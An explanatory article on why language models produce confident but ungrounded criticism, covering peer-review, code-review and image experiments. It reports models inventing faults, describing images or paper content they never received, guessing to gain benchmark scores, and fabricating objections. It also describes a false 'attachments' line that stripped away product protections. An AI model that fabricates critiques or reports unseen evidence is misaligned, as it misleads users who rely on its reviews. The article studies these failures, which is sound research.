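# Ungrounded criticism from language models: confident fault-finding without the facts

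## What makes a criticism ungrounded

A language model's criticism is ungrounded when its factual premises have no support in anything the model could consult when it answered. Researchers now use large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to review papers, programmers use them to look for bugs, and lawyers use them to attack their own drafts. Part of the reason is the volume of work to review. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test collection for spotting false claims in peer reviews, puts submissions to the major conferences on language technology at about 3,400 in 2020 and over 8,000 in 2025. The reviews these models write read well, but some of the criticisms in them are ungrounded. For example, a model may report that a paper lacks an experiment which the paper describes, or object to a chart that nobody sent.

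### Five criticisms of one study

Suppose someone pastes this invented summary into a chatbot and asks for the study's weaknesses.

> Researchers gave 60 eight-year-olds a reading app for twelve weeks. A lottery assigned another 60 from the same schools to ordinary lessons. The pupils' own teachers marked the final test, the Marlow Scale. Nine pupils gave up on the app before the end, and the researchers left them out of the averages. App users scored seven points higher than the rest (Figure 2). The researchers conclude that the app improves reading.

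The chatbot lists five:

- The averages omit the pupils who gave up on the app, which may make it look better than it is.
- The teachers knew which pupils had used the app when they marked the test.
- The study has no comparison group.
- The error bars in Figure 2 overlap, so the difference could be chance.
- The Marlow Scale is too easy for eight-year-olds, most of whom get full marks.

Only the complaint about the averages is both grounded and correct. According to the summary, nine pupils quit and the researchers dropped them, and pupils who quit a reading app may well be the ones it was not helping.

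The complaint about the teachers is grounded in the summary, because teachers who mark their own pupils' tests usually know whose test it is. It would still be mistaken if the pupils had typed their answers and an assistant had removed the names. The summary leaves out any such step, so a careful human reader would have made the same mistake.

The claim about the comparison group contradicts the text, in which 60 pupils had ordinary lessons. The remark about error bars (the lines on a chart that mark the uncertainty of each value) concerns a figure that the user never supplied. Suppose the Marlow Scale is a regional test whose typical scores appear only in a printed manual that no model saw in training. A teacher who uses the test would know whether the complaint about it is fair, but the model lacks that knowledge and the summary doesn't supply it.

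All five come in the same assured tone, and a reader with only the chatbot's list could not sort them.

### What the model has to go on

A criticism is a negative judgement of a work or a person, together with the reasons given for it. The critic is the model asked to find faults, whether as a reviewer, judge or code checker. The evidence available to it when it answers consists of the text and images in its input, the results of any tools it uses, and what it learned in training. A criticism is grounded when this evidence supports its factual premises.

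A criticism can be ungrounded only in its factual premises. "The study has no comparison group, so its conclusion is weak" has a factual premise that anyone with the summary can check, while "The writing is dull" has hardly any. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction by setting aside a reviewer's opinions and testing only the claims about the paper.

Their rule is also narrower in that it accepts only the submitted paper as evidence. They count a review claim as hallucinated if the paper does not support it or shows it to be incorrect. This works for a benchmark, where the paper is the one thing every checker has. In real reviewing, a critic who correctly recalls that somebody published the same result years ago would be counted as hallucinating. Counting training knowledge as evidence avoids this problem, but outsiders can rarely see what a model learned. Shao (2025), in *New sources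 of inaccuracy?*, notes how little information there is about which data developers use and how those data shape a model. Nobody outside the developer can therefore settle whether some criticisms that rest on knowledge of a field were grounded.

A criticism can be ungrounded in three ways. With *missing evidence*, the model never received the document, image or record that it judges, as in the Figure 2 example. Some researchers call a model's confident description of an absent image a "mirage". With *unused evidence*, the model received the document, but the document contradicts or answers the criticism, as in the comparison group example. With *evidence out of reach*, the judgement needs field knowledge, later events or a test the model could not run. This category includes the Marlow Scale example and a claim that a program crashes on large files, made by a model that can read the program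 but not run it.

Missing evidence and unused evidence can look the same to a reader. In May 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a weblog on language models, converted a file with one white page and one black page into images and asked GPT-4.1 mini to describe them. It reported a red maple leaf and the silhouette of a cat. The conversion probably worked and the model probably received the pages, because the larger GPT-4.1 got them through the same tool and correctly described them as blank. Without that comparison, the obvious guess would be that the images never arrived. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Sending the document again helps only if the evidence was missing, and a claim whose evidence is out of reach needs an expert or a test.

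When evidence is missing or out of reach, a model should abstain, either by declining to judge or by saying that the evidence is insufficient. A model that says "Figure 2 did not come through, so I can't assess it" abstains on one point and can still judge the rest. Under the grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), any expression of missing knowledge or high uncertainty counts as abstention, but an answer that takes the question exactly as written with too few caveats does not. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, organizes the reasons for abstaining around three considerations, of which only the first two bear on criticism: whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is, and whether answering would conflict with human values.

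A request for weaknesses presupposes that there are some, so the answer "I found no serious weakness" challenges its premise. The instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) count challenging a false premise as abstention, using the example of a question about whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. But a model that has read a study and found it sound has judged it favourably, so its answer should not be grouped with "I could not open the file".

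Models have a poor record at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a range of models, up to GPT-4o and o1, and found that questions without sufficient evidence were among the persistently hard ones. Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one dataset of known unknowns to almost none on a medical dataset. This suggests that the skill varies with the kind of question. The results are weaker evidence of how often current models abstain, because the models tested are now well out of date.

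### Grounded, true, faithful

The teachers in the example show that a grounded criticism can be false. An ungrounded claim can also be true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people mark every part of a machine-written news summary that the article did not support. One system added the year 2016 to its summary of a story about the London mayoral election. The year was right, although the article never gave it. Correct additions like this were rare in their sample, where over 90% of the material that the systems added from outside the article was wrong.

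Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a very different split. Of 2,838 names, dates and numbers in summaries by a later system, 15.5% were true but unsupported by the article, and 14.8% were unsupported and false. They labelled a detail false when they could find nothing online either way, so the true share may be a little low. The two teams counted different units and tested different systems, so neither percentage should be applied to criticism by today's models. But lack of support and falsehood are different properties there too, and how much they overlap depends on what one counts.

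A criticism that is true but unsupported is usually one that could be made of almost any paper, such as "too few baselines" (a baseline is an existing method against which researchers compare their own). *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that weak comparison with baselines was a particularly common complaint in model-written reviews, while human reviewers focused more on computing costs. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched reviews for stock phrases such as "hyperparameter sensitivity" or "real-world datasets". Depending on the phrase, a Llama model used it on 9 to 37 of 50 papers, a Qwen model on 2 to 24, and a GPT model on 0 to 8. No phrase appeared more than 14 times across 192 human reviews. The models differed greatly in how often they used these phrases, but the counts do not show how many of the papers had the fault.

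A critic that sends the same complaint to fifty papers will be right about a few. If it saw only the titles, the complaint was ungrounded every time, and true by luck in those few cases. If it had the full papers, the complaint is grounded in those few cases because the evidence supports it, however the model arrived at it. The objection to such generic remarks, even when they are grounded, is that they can apply to every paper without identifying a problem in any. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) reproduces a prompt that warns the reviewing model against "could add more details", because details can always be added, even to a good description.

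A correct verdict can also come with an invented reason. Suppose the chatbot had said that the reading study's conclusion was too strong *because it had no comparison group*. The verdict would have been defensible because of the nine missing pupils, but the reason would have been false. Scoring only the verdict would count this as a success. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) therefore grades the verdict and the reason separately. A judge model compares a correct answer with one that contains a planted error, and a second model then grades the judge's explanation. The explanation fails if it names a different error or merely calls one answer better.

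The remaining property is faithfulness. A faithful reason is a stated reason that helped produce the verdict. Suppose the chatbot marks the reading study down because the user mentioned that a student wrote it, but cites the nine missing pupils as its reason. That reason is true and grounded, but it isn't faithful because it didn't contribute to the verdict. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. They worry about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. They argue that nobody can assess faithfulness by judging how good an explanation seems, because that measures plausibility. They also argue that faithfulness is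 a matter of degree.

Models sometimes reach the right verdict without checking the answer themselves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer, another criticises it and a third judges. One of the judges, gpt-oss, tended to skip its own checking when it had opening statements from both the proposer and the critic, even when its verdict was correct. The critics also produced what the paper calls fabricated objections to correct answers. On programming problems, these objections came from tracing through the code and getting a step wrong. Critics almost never fabricated objections on ARC, another set of questions.

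### The trouble with "hallucination"

Most people would call all of this hallucination, a term that goes back to how models write. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It takes everything so far, including the document, the request and its own unfinished answer, computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it and repeats. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* points out that nothing in this process checks whether the text is true. This applies to a model without tools. A system that can search the web or run code adds the results to its input, and they can correct it.

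According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), researchers first used "hallucination" for machine translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summaries extended it to any passage the document does not support, whether or not it is true. Later it came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong. In the paper's example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no address. This answer is correct as general knowledge but counts as a hallucination under the definition used for summaries.

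Surveys now commonly divide hallucinations into "factuality" hallucinations, which conflict with the world, and "faithfulness" hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the second kind with a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the article says it approved one. "Faithful" here means true to the input, not that a stated reason drove a verdict. The surveys also disagree about whether a correct statement can be a hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts one as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, whereas Liu and colleagues require that some claim be false according to the reference the evaluator has chosen. If the error bars in Figure 2 do happen to overlap, the chatbot's remark is still plainly ungrounded, but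 it isn't a hallucination on Liu and colleagues' definition, provided the reference is the real study.

In ordinary use, people apply the word even more broadly. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, quotes the media-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield, who thinks the term is "nearly worthless" now that people use it for any error or imperfect summary. Caulfield's example was a set of wrong answers that accurately summarised misinformation on the web. Readers had raised the same objection in December 2024, when Willison used the word for a Google search summary announcing a sequel to the film *Encanto*. The summary had drawn on a wiki of films invented by fans, and readers told him that the model had done its job. The objection is fair, because a criticism that repeats a bad source is grounded even though it is mistaken. The remedy in that case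 is a better source, whereas a criticism that contradicts a good source calls for a critic that uses the document.

### An invented weakness has no title to look up

*Hallucinated scepticism*, a July column by the lawyer Yule Guttenbeil (2026) in the Australian outlet Lawyers Weekly, describes a version of the problem that many users will recognise. Guttenbeil gives chatbots his strongest documents and asks them to attack the arguments. They list strengths and weaknesses, but the weaknesses, he writes, are points that the document already answers, and sometimes the same points the chatbot praised a few lines earlier. This is unused evidence, in the terms above. Guttenbeil calls it "hallucinated scepticism" and describes it as a cousin of the fabricated case citation.

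His column is a practitioner's description and should carry the weight of one. Guttenbeil gives no count of documents or of criticisms, and he is both the author of the texts and the judge of whether they had already met the objection. An author can easily think that page three disposes of a point when a reader finds page three unconvincing. "The document never addresses this" is a factual claim, and the document can refute it. "The document addresses this badly" is an opinion that a good critic might hold. (He also reports that models concede when he pushes back, which is weak evidence about how they arrived at the criticism.)

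I think he is right that the fake citation is the easier of the two to catch, and this is the column's best point.

A search of a legal database shows within minutes whether a cited case exists. That is why the researcher Damien Charlotin can keep a public list of court decisions confirming that a party relied on invented material. According to Willison, the list held 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025 and 168 by early July. A list of invented weaknesses could not grow that way, because a weakness has no title or docket number to look up, and checking it requires someone who knows the work or reads it.

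The amount of reading needed to check a criticism depends on what it claims. A single sentence in the summary refutes the claim that the study had no comparison group, and a reader who knows where to look can find it in seconds. Confirming that a forty-page paper *never* discusses a problem means reading all forty pages, and Lin and colleagues note that checking a review can require combining evidence from the methods, tables and appendices. Reading the study, however carefully, would not help check the claim about the Marlow Scale.

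Misreadings are harder to notice than made-up facts, too. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked three commercial tools questions about 300 documents on the American TikTok dispute and found unsupported statements in 12 of 40 answers. Mostly the tools added confident descriptions of what a document was for, or presented one senator's opinion as fact. Few of the errors involved invented names or numbers. The sample was small and a single person did the coding, but they argue persuasively that people miss such errors because they sound plausible and fit the story the reader expects. A made-up weakness is easy to miss for the same reason, particularly for a reader who asked for weaknesses. Guttenbeil observes that many people give a document to a chatbot because they lack the expertise or time to read it critically themselves.

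## Theory: why a model reports faults it cannot see

Most explanations of ungrounded criticism were first developed to explain why language models give wrong birthdays or cite papers that don't exist, and some apply to criticism better than others. Several could be true at once, but they predict different things, so experiments can help separate them.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

The best-known account is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Nature published the peer-reviewed version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

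In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Some of what it learns is regular, like spelling, and some consists of one-off facts, like the birthday of a little-known person. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that can't tell them apart will make errors when it writes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the training text contains no errors. Criticism involves both kinds of knowledge. Reviewers complain about tests in regular ways, and a model can learn these without learning whether a complaint is true of a particular test, such as the Marlow Scale.

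Later training should correct such errors, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, and graders give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess then scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it got over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

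The remedy they propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points and abstention still earns 0, the expected score for answering is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

Multiplying by (1−t) leaves p − t, so answering pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. A model with a 20% chance of being right then expects 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points from answering, where ordinary grading would have given it +0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2. The formula gives 3, and so does the Nature version.)

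If models guess because wrong answers have not been penalized, they should still guess too much when wrong answers are penalized, and this is roughly what happens. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions and told them the scoring rule. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, the score for declining every question.

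Other experiments differ on how much models adjust. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found more control in Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. Without a stated threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 39%. It also responded to stated thresholds, but gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have.

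These results show that models answer too readily, but not that benchmark scoring is the cause. Showing that would require training copies of one model under different penalties. Related work tries to train a single model to follow whatever confidence target the user states. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt failed because, according to its developers, the wide range of targets made it hard for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

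### Is "no fault found" a blank answer?

Kalai and colleagues write about factual questions. Guttenbeil, the lawyer who coined "hallucinated scepticism", extends their argument to criticism. Guttenbeil says a model asked for a critique makes up a weakness because it treats "I cannot find a real flaw" as a blank answer. This extension holds only under some kinds of scoring.

Right-or-wrong grading alone gives a critic no reason to invent faults in work that is probably sound. Suppose that, on the critic's evidence, a work is sound with probability q, and the critic's best guess at a specific fault is right with probability g. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, the verdict "no fault" has an expected score of q, and the guess has an expected score of g. With q = 0.6 and g = 0.2, "no fault" scores three times as much on average, even though errors carry no penalty.

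If every item in a test has a planted flaw, q is zero and answering "no fault" always fails. If graders count the real faults in a list and ignore the false ones, each extra complaint can gain a point but never lose one. A critic that lists six complaints, each with a 20% chance of being right, then has an expected score of 1.2, and the 4.8 complaints expected to be false don't lower it. If graders instead subtract 3 points for each false complaint, the same list has an expected score of −13.2.

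Guttenbeil's version therefore predicts that critics will invent fewer faults if developers train and select them on tests that include sound work and count false alarms. It does not easily explain a result from programming. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had five models judge whether programs met their written requirements. The models frequently rejected correct programs, even though "Yes, it does" was a complete answer and not the equivalent of leaving the question blank. They may have carried over a habit from other tests.

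### Requests that assume a fault

Many review forms have a compulsory "weaknesses" field. Perhaps the field itself produces the weakness.

A model may report faults it cannot see because it learned to write from text in which the words after the heading "Weaknesses" nearly always describe a weakness. A weakness is therefore the likely continuation, whatever the work is like. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic show a similar effect with facts. When they had the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". The sentence assumes that Batkin plays some sport, and any sport completes it. When they rephrased it as a user's question, the model replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. The rephrasing also introduced the chat format, in which training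 had made the model more cautious, so the example illustrates the hypothesis without testing it.

A compulsory field needn't lead to ungrounded criticism. For the reading study, "The study covers only eight-year-olds" would fill the field, and the summary supports it. Most long documents have enough small limitations to fill a form honestly. If the hypothesis is right, ungrounded criticism should therefore be most common where there are few small, true complaints to make, as with a correct ten-line program. The number of complaints should also depend more on the number of slots than on the quality of the work.

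A request for faults is sometimes evidence that a fault exists. A person who asks what is wrong with a contract may have noticed something, and that is a fair reason to look harder. When every reviewer has to fill in a form, its request for faults provides no such evidence.

There is little evidence so far. Guttenbeil tells the model that "this argument is sound" is an acceptable answer, and finds that this helps but is "still not perfect". In his experience the worst criticism comes in the first few replies. He partly blames the default instructions in consumer products, though he doesn't describe having seen them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that more detailed prompts can increase fault-finding in correct code, but the proper test is an experiment that gives the model sound work and varies only the request.

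### Why better work attracts a larger share of false criticism

Even a critic whose habits never change, whether human or model, will be wrong more often about good work, because good work has fewer real faults to find.

Let π be the share of works that have a fault, r the detection rate (the share of faulty works in which the critic finds the fault) and f the false alarm rate (the share of sound works in which it reports one anyway). Out of all works, the critic correctly reports a fault in πr of them and falsely reports one in (1−π)f. The share of its reports that are real is therefore

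πr / (πr + (1−π)f)

Take a critic with r = 0.4 and f = 0.3, figures chosen only for illustration, and give it 1,000 works.

| Works with a fault | Real faults reported | False reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (π = 0.5) | 200 | 150 | 57% |
| 250 (π = 0.25) | 100 | 225 | 31% |
| 100 (π = 0.1) | 40 | 270 | 13% |

The critic in the last row does hardly better than someone accusing works at random, who would be right 10% of the time. Even if it found every real fault in that pool, 73% of its reports would still be wrong at the same false alarm rate. To be right half the time at the original detection rate, it would need to cut its false alarms from 30% of sound works to about 4%. When most works are sound, reducing false alarms therefore matters more than improving detection.

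A critic can have a false alarm rate of 30% even if it is rarely wrong about any single fault. Suppose it checks a sound paper for twelve possible faults and wrongly reports each one 3% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will report at least one fault in about 31% of sound papers.

The formula does not explain why a critic has a particular false alarm rate. It also counts every mistaken report, including grounded ones such as the complaint about teachers who turned out to have marked anonymous tests. And it treats r and f as fixed, although both may differ for strong work. The faults in strong work may be subtler, which lowers r, or the work may offer fewer openings for a mistaken objection, which lowers f. Unless f falls a good deal, the same critic's reports should contain a smaller share of real faults for strong work than for weak work.

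### Critics that learn from flawed work

Developers who train a critic need examples for which they know the right answer, and the easiest way to get them is to plant flaws. OpenAI trained CriticGPT partly on code into which people had inserted bugs. A critic trained mostly on flawed work may learn to report flaws regardless of what the work contains.

A calculation shows how much a critic's expectation of faults matters. A hint, such as a confusingly named variable, might be twice as common in faulty programs as in sound ones. If 90% of the training programs are faulty, the odds of a fault are 9 to 1 before the hint and 18 to 1 after it, a probability of about 95%, so reporting a fault is sensible. In a pool where 10% are faulty, the same hint raises the odds from 1 to 9 to only 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. A critic that still reported a fault whenever it saw the hint would be wrong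 about four times out of five. If critics do carry over this expectation from training, adding sound work to the training examples should lower the false alarm rate, though the critic would also miss more faults.

Rewards for style may also lead a model to report faults it cannot see. After the first stage of training, developers reward a model for answers that people or other models prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the reward favours length and confidence over accuracy, the model shifts towards detailed fabrication. It adds that models used as judges prefer longer answers even when these contain errors, and often miss subtle inaccuracies. A grader who never opened the reading study might well prefer "The error bars in Figure 2 overlap" to "Figure 2 did not come through". If so, critiques should grow longer and more specific during this later stage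 of training, without a rise in the share of complaints that are true.

Training for approval makes a less clear prediction. Guttenbeil cites a study in which 11 models affirmed users' views and actions roughly 50% more often than people did, which suggests that a user who shares a draft should get flattery. He argues that a thorough-looking review wins approval too. That is plausible, but an explanation that fits both praise and fault-finding doesn't predict which one a model will give. To be testable, it has to specify which responses please which users. For example, it might predict that models are gentler with work that users call their own and harsher when users ask for an attack or attribute the work to somebody else.

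### Expectation in place of evidence

Some models make the same remarks about paper after paper, as the counts of stock phrases showed. One explanation is that models learn which faults are common in a field and report those, whatever the document contains.

Knowing what usually goes wrong helps a critic decide where to look. Suppose that in 40% of school trials the teachers mark their own pupils' tests. A model that had seen only the title of the reading study could fairly warn that the teachers may have done so in this trial, but a 40% chance doesn't justify stating that they did. That criticism would be ungrounded even though the model had drawn on real knowledge of school trials.

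If expectation produces the complaints, they should be generic and stay much the same when somebody withholds the document or swaps it for another. If rewards for detail produce them, they should instead contain invented details, such as overlapping error bars. The kind of complaint a model makes is therefore a clue to its source.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models judged whether functions were correct. They systematically underrated code written by humans and overrated code written by models. The judges may have expected correct code to look familiar, although the ratings alone can't establish that. In some mistaken rejections, they complained about elements that weren't visible in the excerpt, even though these belonged to Java's standard library. When they approved faulty code, it was most often because they had missed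 a bug.

A model's training data also ends at a cutoff date. If a well-known company had launched a product before the cutoff, the training text would almost certainly mention it, so the lack of any mention is good evidence that the product didn't exist. A product said to have launched after the cutoff would be missing from the text whether or not it was real, so its absence is no evidence. A model that doesn't allow for this will call true statements fabricated, as models have done with recent news. If this explanation is right, these accusations should cluster on events after the cutoff and become rare once the model can search the web.

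### How a model settles whether it can answer

The explanations so far leave out the model's internal workings. Interpretability researchers examine these workings and look for the signals that determine whether the model answers or abstains.

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how one feature strengthens or weakens another. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default. An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin strengthens them, and the model replies that it doesn't know. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays.

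To test this explanation, the researchers changed the features directly. Strengthening the "known" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made the model express uncertainty. The work confirmed and extended *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which strengthening a signal for unknown names made a model refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player.

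The case most relevant to criticism is an error the model made without any tampering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. It replied that it didn't know when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known" features, and this familiarity apparently led the model to answer even though it didn't have the fact in question. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

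The researchers report that their method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are successes. They also needed unusually strong interventions to change the model's behaviour. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, so the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten smaller open models with a different method. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared the scores of its strongest opening for an answer and its strongest opening for an abstention, such as "Insufficient evidence". The higher-scoring option matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The scores tended to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so the models carried some internal sign that an answer was lacking.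 Even so, the answer scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

Models may answer when they should abstain because the parts of the network that favour answering act mainly in the earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Moderately amplifying the second group cut unwarranted answers by about a third, but raised needless abstentions from an already high 32% to about 42%. A small classifier trained on the internal signals judged whether to answer more accurately than the models did.

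Two of the three question sets in that study come with a text that lacks the information needed to answer, in one of them because someone removed a supporting document. These sets are much closer to the case of the missing Figure 2 than a question about Michael Batkin is. But each question calls for one answer, and Nguyen and colleagues mostly measure a single decision that the model makes before its first word. A review contains dozens of claims, and a model may have good evidence for some and none for others. Neither team traced a model while it criticised a document.

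A familiar subject might have the same effect as Karpathy's name. Models are trained on a great deal of text about classroom trials and error bars, and this familiarity might suppress the "can't answer" signal even when the model hasn't been given the figure. If so, a model given only a title should invent more criticism of a paper on a famous topic than of one on an obscure topic.

The complaint that the study has no comparison group needs a different explanation. The summary shows whether the study has one, and Nguyen and colleagues explicitly leave aside wrong answers to answerable questions. A stronger tendency to abstain wouldn't have helped, because the model already had the answer.

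## What models say when the evidence is withheld

Researchers have asked models to judge papers and images that the models never received. These experiments leave little doubt about whether a claim is grounded, because a model can't base its description of an X-ray on an image that nobody attached.

### Empty papers and bare titles

In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted an empty paper to three automated reviewing systems, all running on GPT-4o. Two of them, AgentReview and the reviewer built into AI Scientist (a program meant to do research on its own), detected that the paper was empty. The third, LLM Review, produced a fluent review that praised "a novel methodology" and good writing.

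The researchers then added content in stages, using submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. LLM Review writes comments but doesn't give a score, so a second model, trained on human reviews from the conference, estimated a rating from the comments.

| What the system received | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
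|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 ± 0.98 | 2.96 ± 0.28 | 4.83 ± 0.60 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 ± 0.58 | 3.36 ± 0.80 | 5.76 ± 0.42 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 ± 0.60 | 3.41 ± 0.91 | 5.82 ± 0.38 |

The two systems that had detected the empty paper still gave ratings when they had only a title. A title gives almost no information about whether a study is sound, so the right response was to give no rating. Yet on average, a title alone scored as high as or higher than 42% of full papers. All three systems rated titles lower than full papers, but for AI Scientist the difference was less than half a point.

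Ye and colleagues also treat the near-equal ratings in the last two rows as a clear sign of unreliability. That is less convincing, because an abstract and introduction already give a reader a rough idea of the work and its findings. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), a model compared papers with one another, and its correlation with human reviewers was only 0.04 to 0.10 higher with the full text than with abstracts alone. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) found no significant difference between the two inputs for either of the models it tested. Equal averages can also arise when a system gives almost every paper the same middling score.

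A reviewer can therefore reach a rough verdict without seeing most of a paper, but can't give well-founded, detailed reasons for it. For example, a reviewer who has only the introduction doesn't know whether the results section reports error bars. Ye and colleagues published ratings but no count of invented remarks, so their experiment doesn't show how often the reviews of partial papers contained them. GPT-4o may also have been trained on some of these papers, in which case even a review based only on the title could be partly grounded.

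*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes one complete answer to a title-only request. The system it tested, also built on GPT-4o, looked up passages in a store of five papers before answering. Li, Hu and colleagues asked it whether a paper on anonymity in decentralised computing had a strong research background, when the store held only that paper's title. The model answered that it seemed to, and then described a method for recognising names in Chinese text, which it had taken from the abstract of another paper in the batch.

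The mistake is obvious here because the two subjects have nothing in common. If the other paper had also been about decentralised computing, a reader who hadn't seen either could easily have believed the answer. The system's instructions told the model not to give answers such as "I don't know", so the example does not show what it would have done if free to abstain. When the researchers supplied the abstract, the answer became accurate, and adding the introduction or the whole paper barely changed it.

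### Images that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models. Their question set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, but doesn't include the images. One question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers sent the questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. On average, the models gave a confident answer without mentioning the missing image more than 60% of the time.

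The answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted exactly 98 people in a crowd and read out a Texas licence plate. Asked to identify a tissue sample, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the correct textbook details for that tissue. Some newer versions gave such answers at higher rates than the versions they replaced.

GPT-5 graded the answers, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or showed any sign of uncertainty. This is a little harsh, since a reply that declined for some other reason would count too. But *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports a similar range, 57% to 75%, for 14 models on a separate collection of about 19,000 samples.

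Models can describe images they were never given even when told to rely on the evidence. Asadi and colleagues tried a common instruction, which tells the model to base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data". Most models then described absent images 90% to 100% of the time, apparently because the instruction implies that there is visual evidence.

The models noticed missing images more often in ordinary chat products than through APIs, which suggests that the products add some protection. That protection largely disappeared when the researchers put the false line "Number of attachments: 1" before the question.

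They used the same phrase in the experiment most relevant to negative judgements. They told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it to describe "this imaging of my" brain MRI, chest X-ray, ECG, skin mole or pathology slide and give a final diagnosis, repeating each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were frequent. Because the prompt contained a false statement, the results don't show how often a plain request would produce such a diagnosis.

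#### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking a question without its image. In the first, they gave GPT-5.1 the question as if the image were there. In the second, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower on all three question sets when the model was told about the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without this warning in 23 subjects and worse in five.

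The researchers infer that models have two ways of working. A model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it responds as if an image exists, and answers more cautiously when the prompt makes clear that it is guessing. That may be right, but the researchers didn't examine the model's internal workings, and the second prompt also asked for a written reason, which alone could have changed the answers. It is more certain that a researcher who wants to know how a model behaves when a file goes missing shouldn't tell the model that it is missing.

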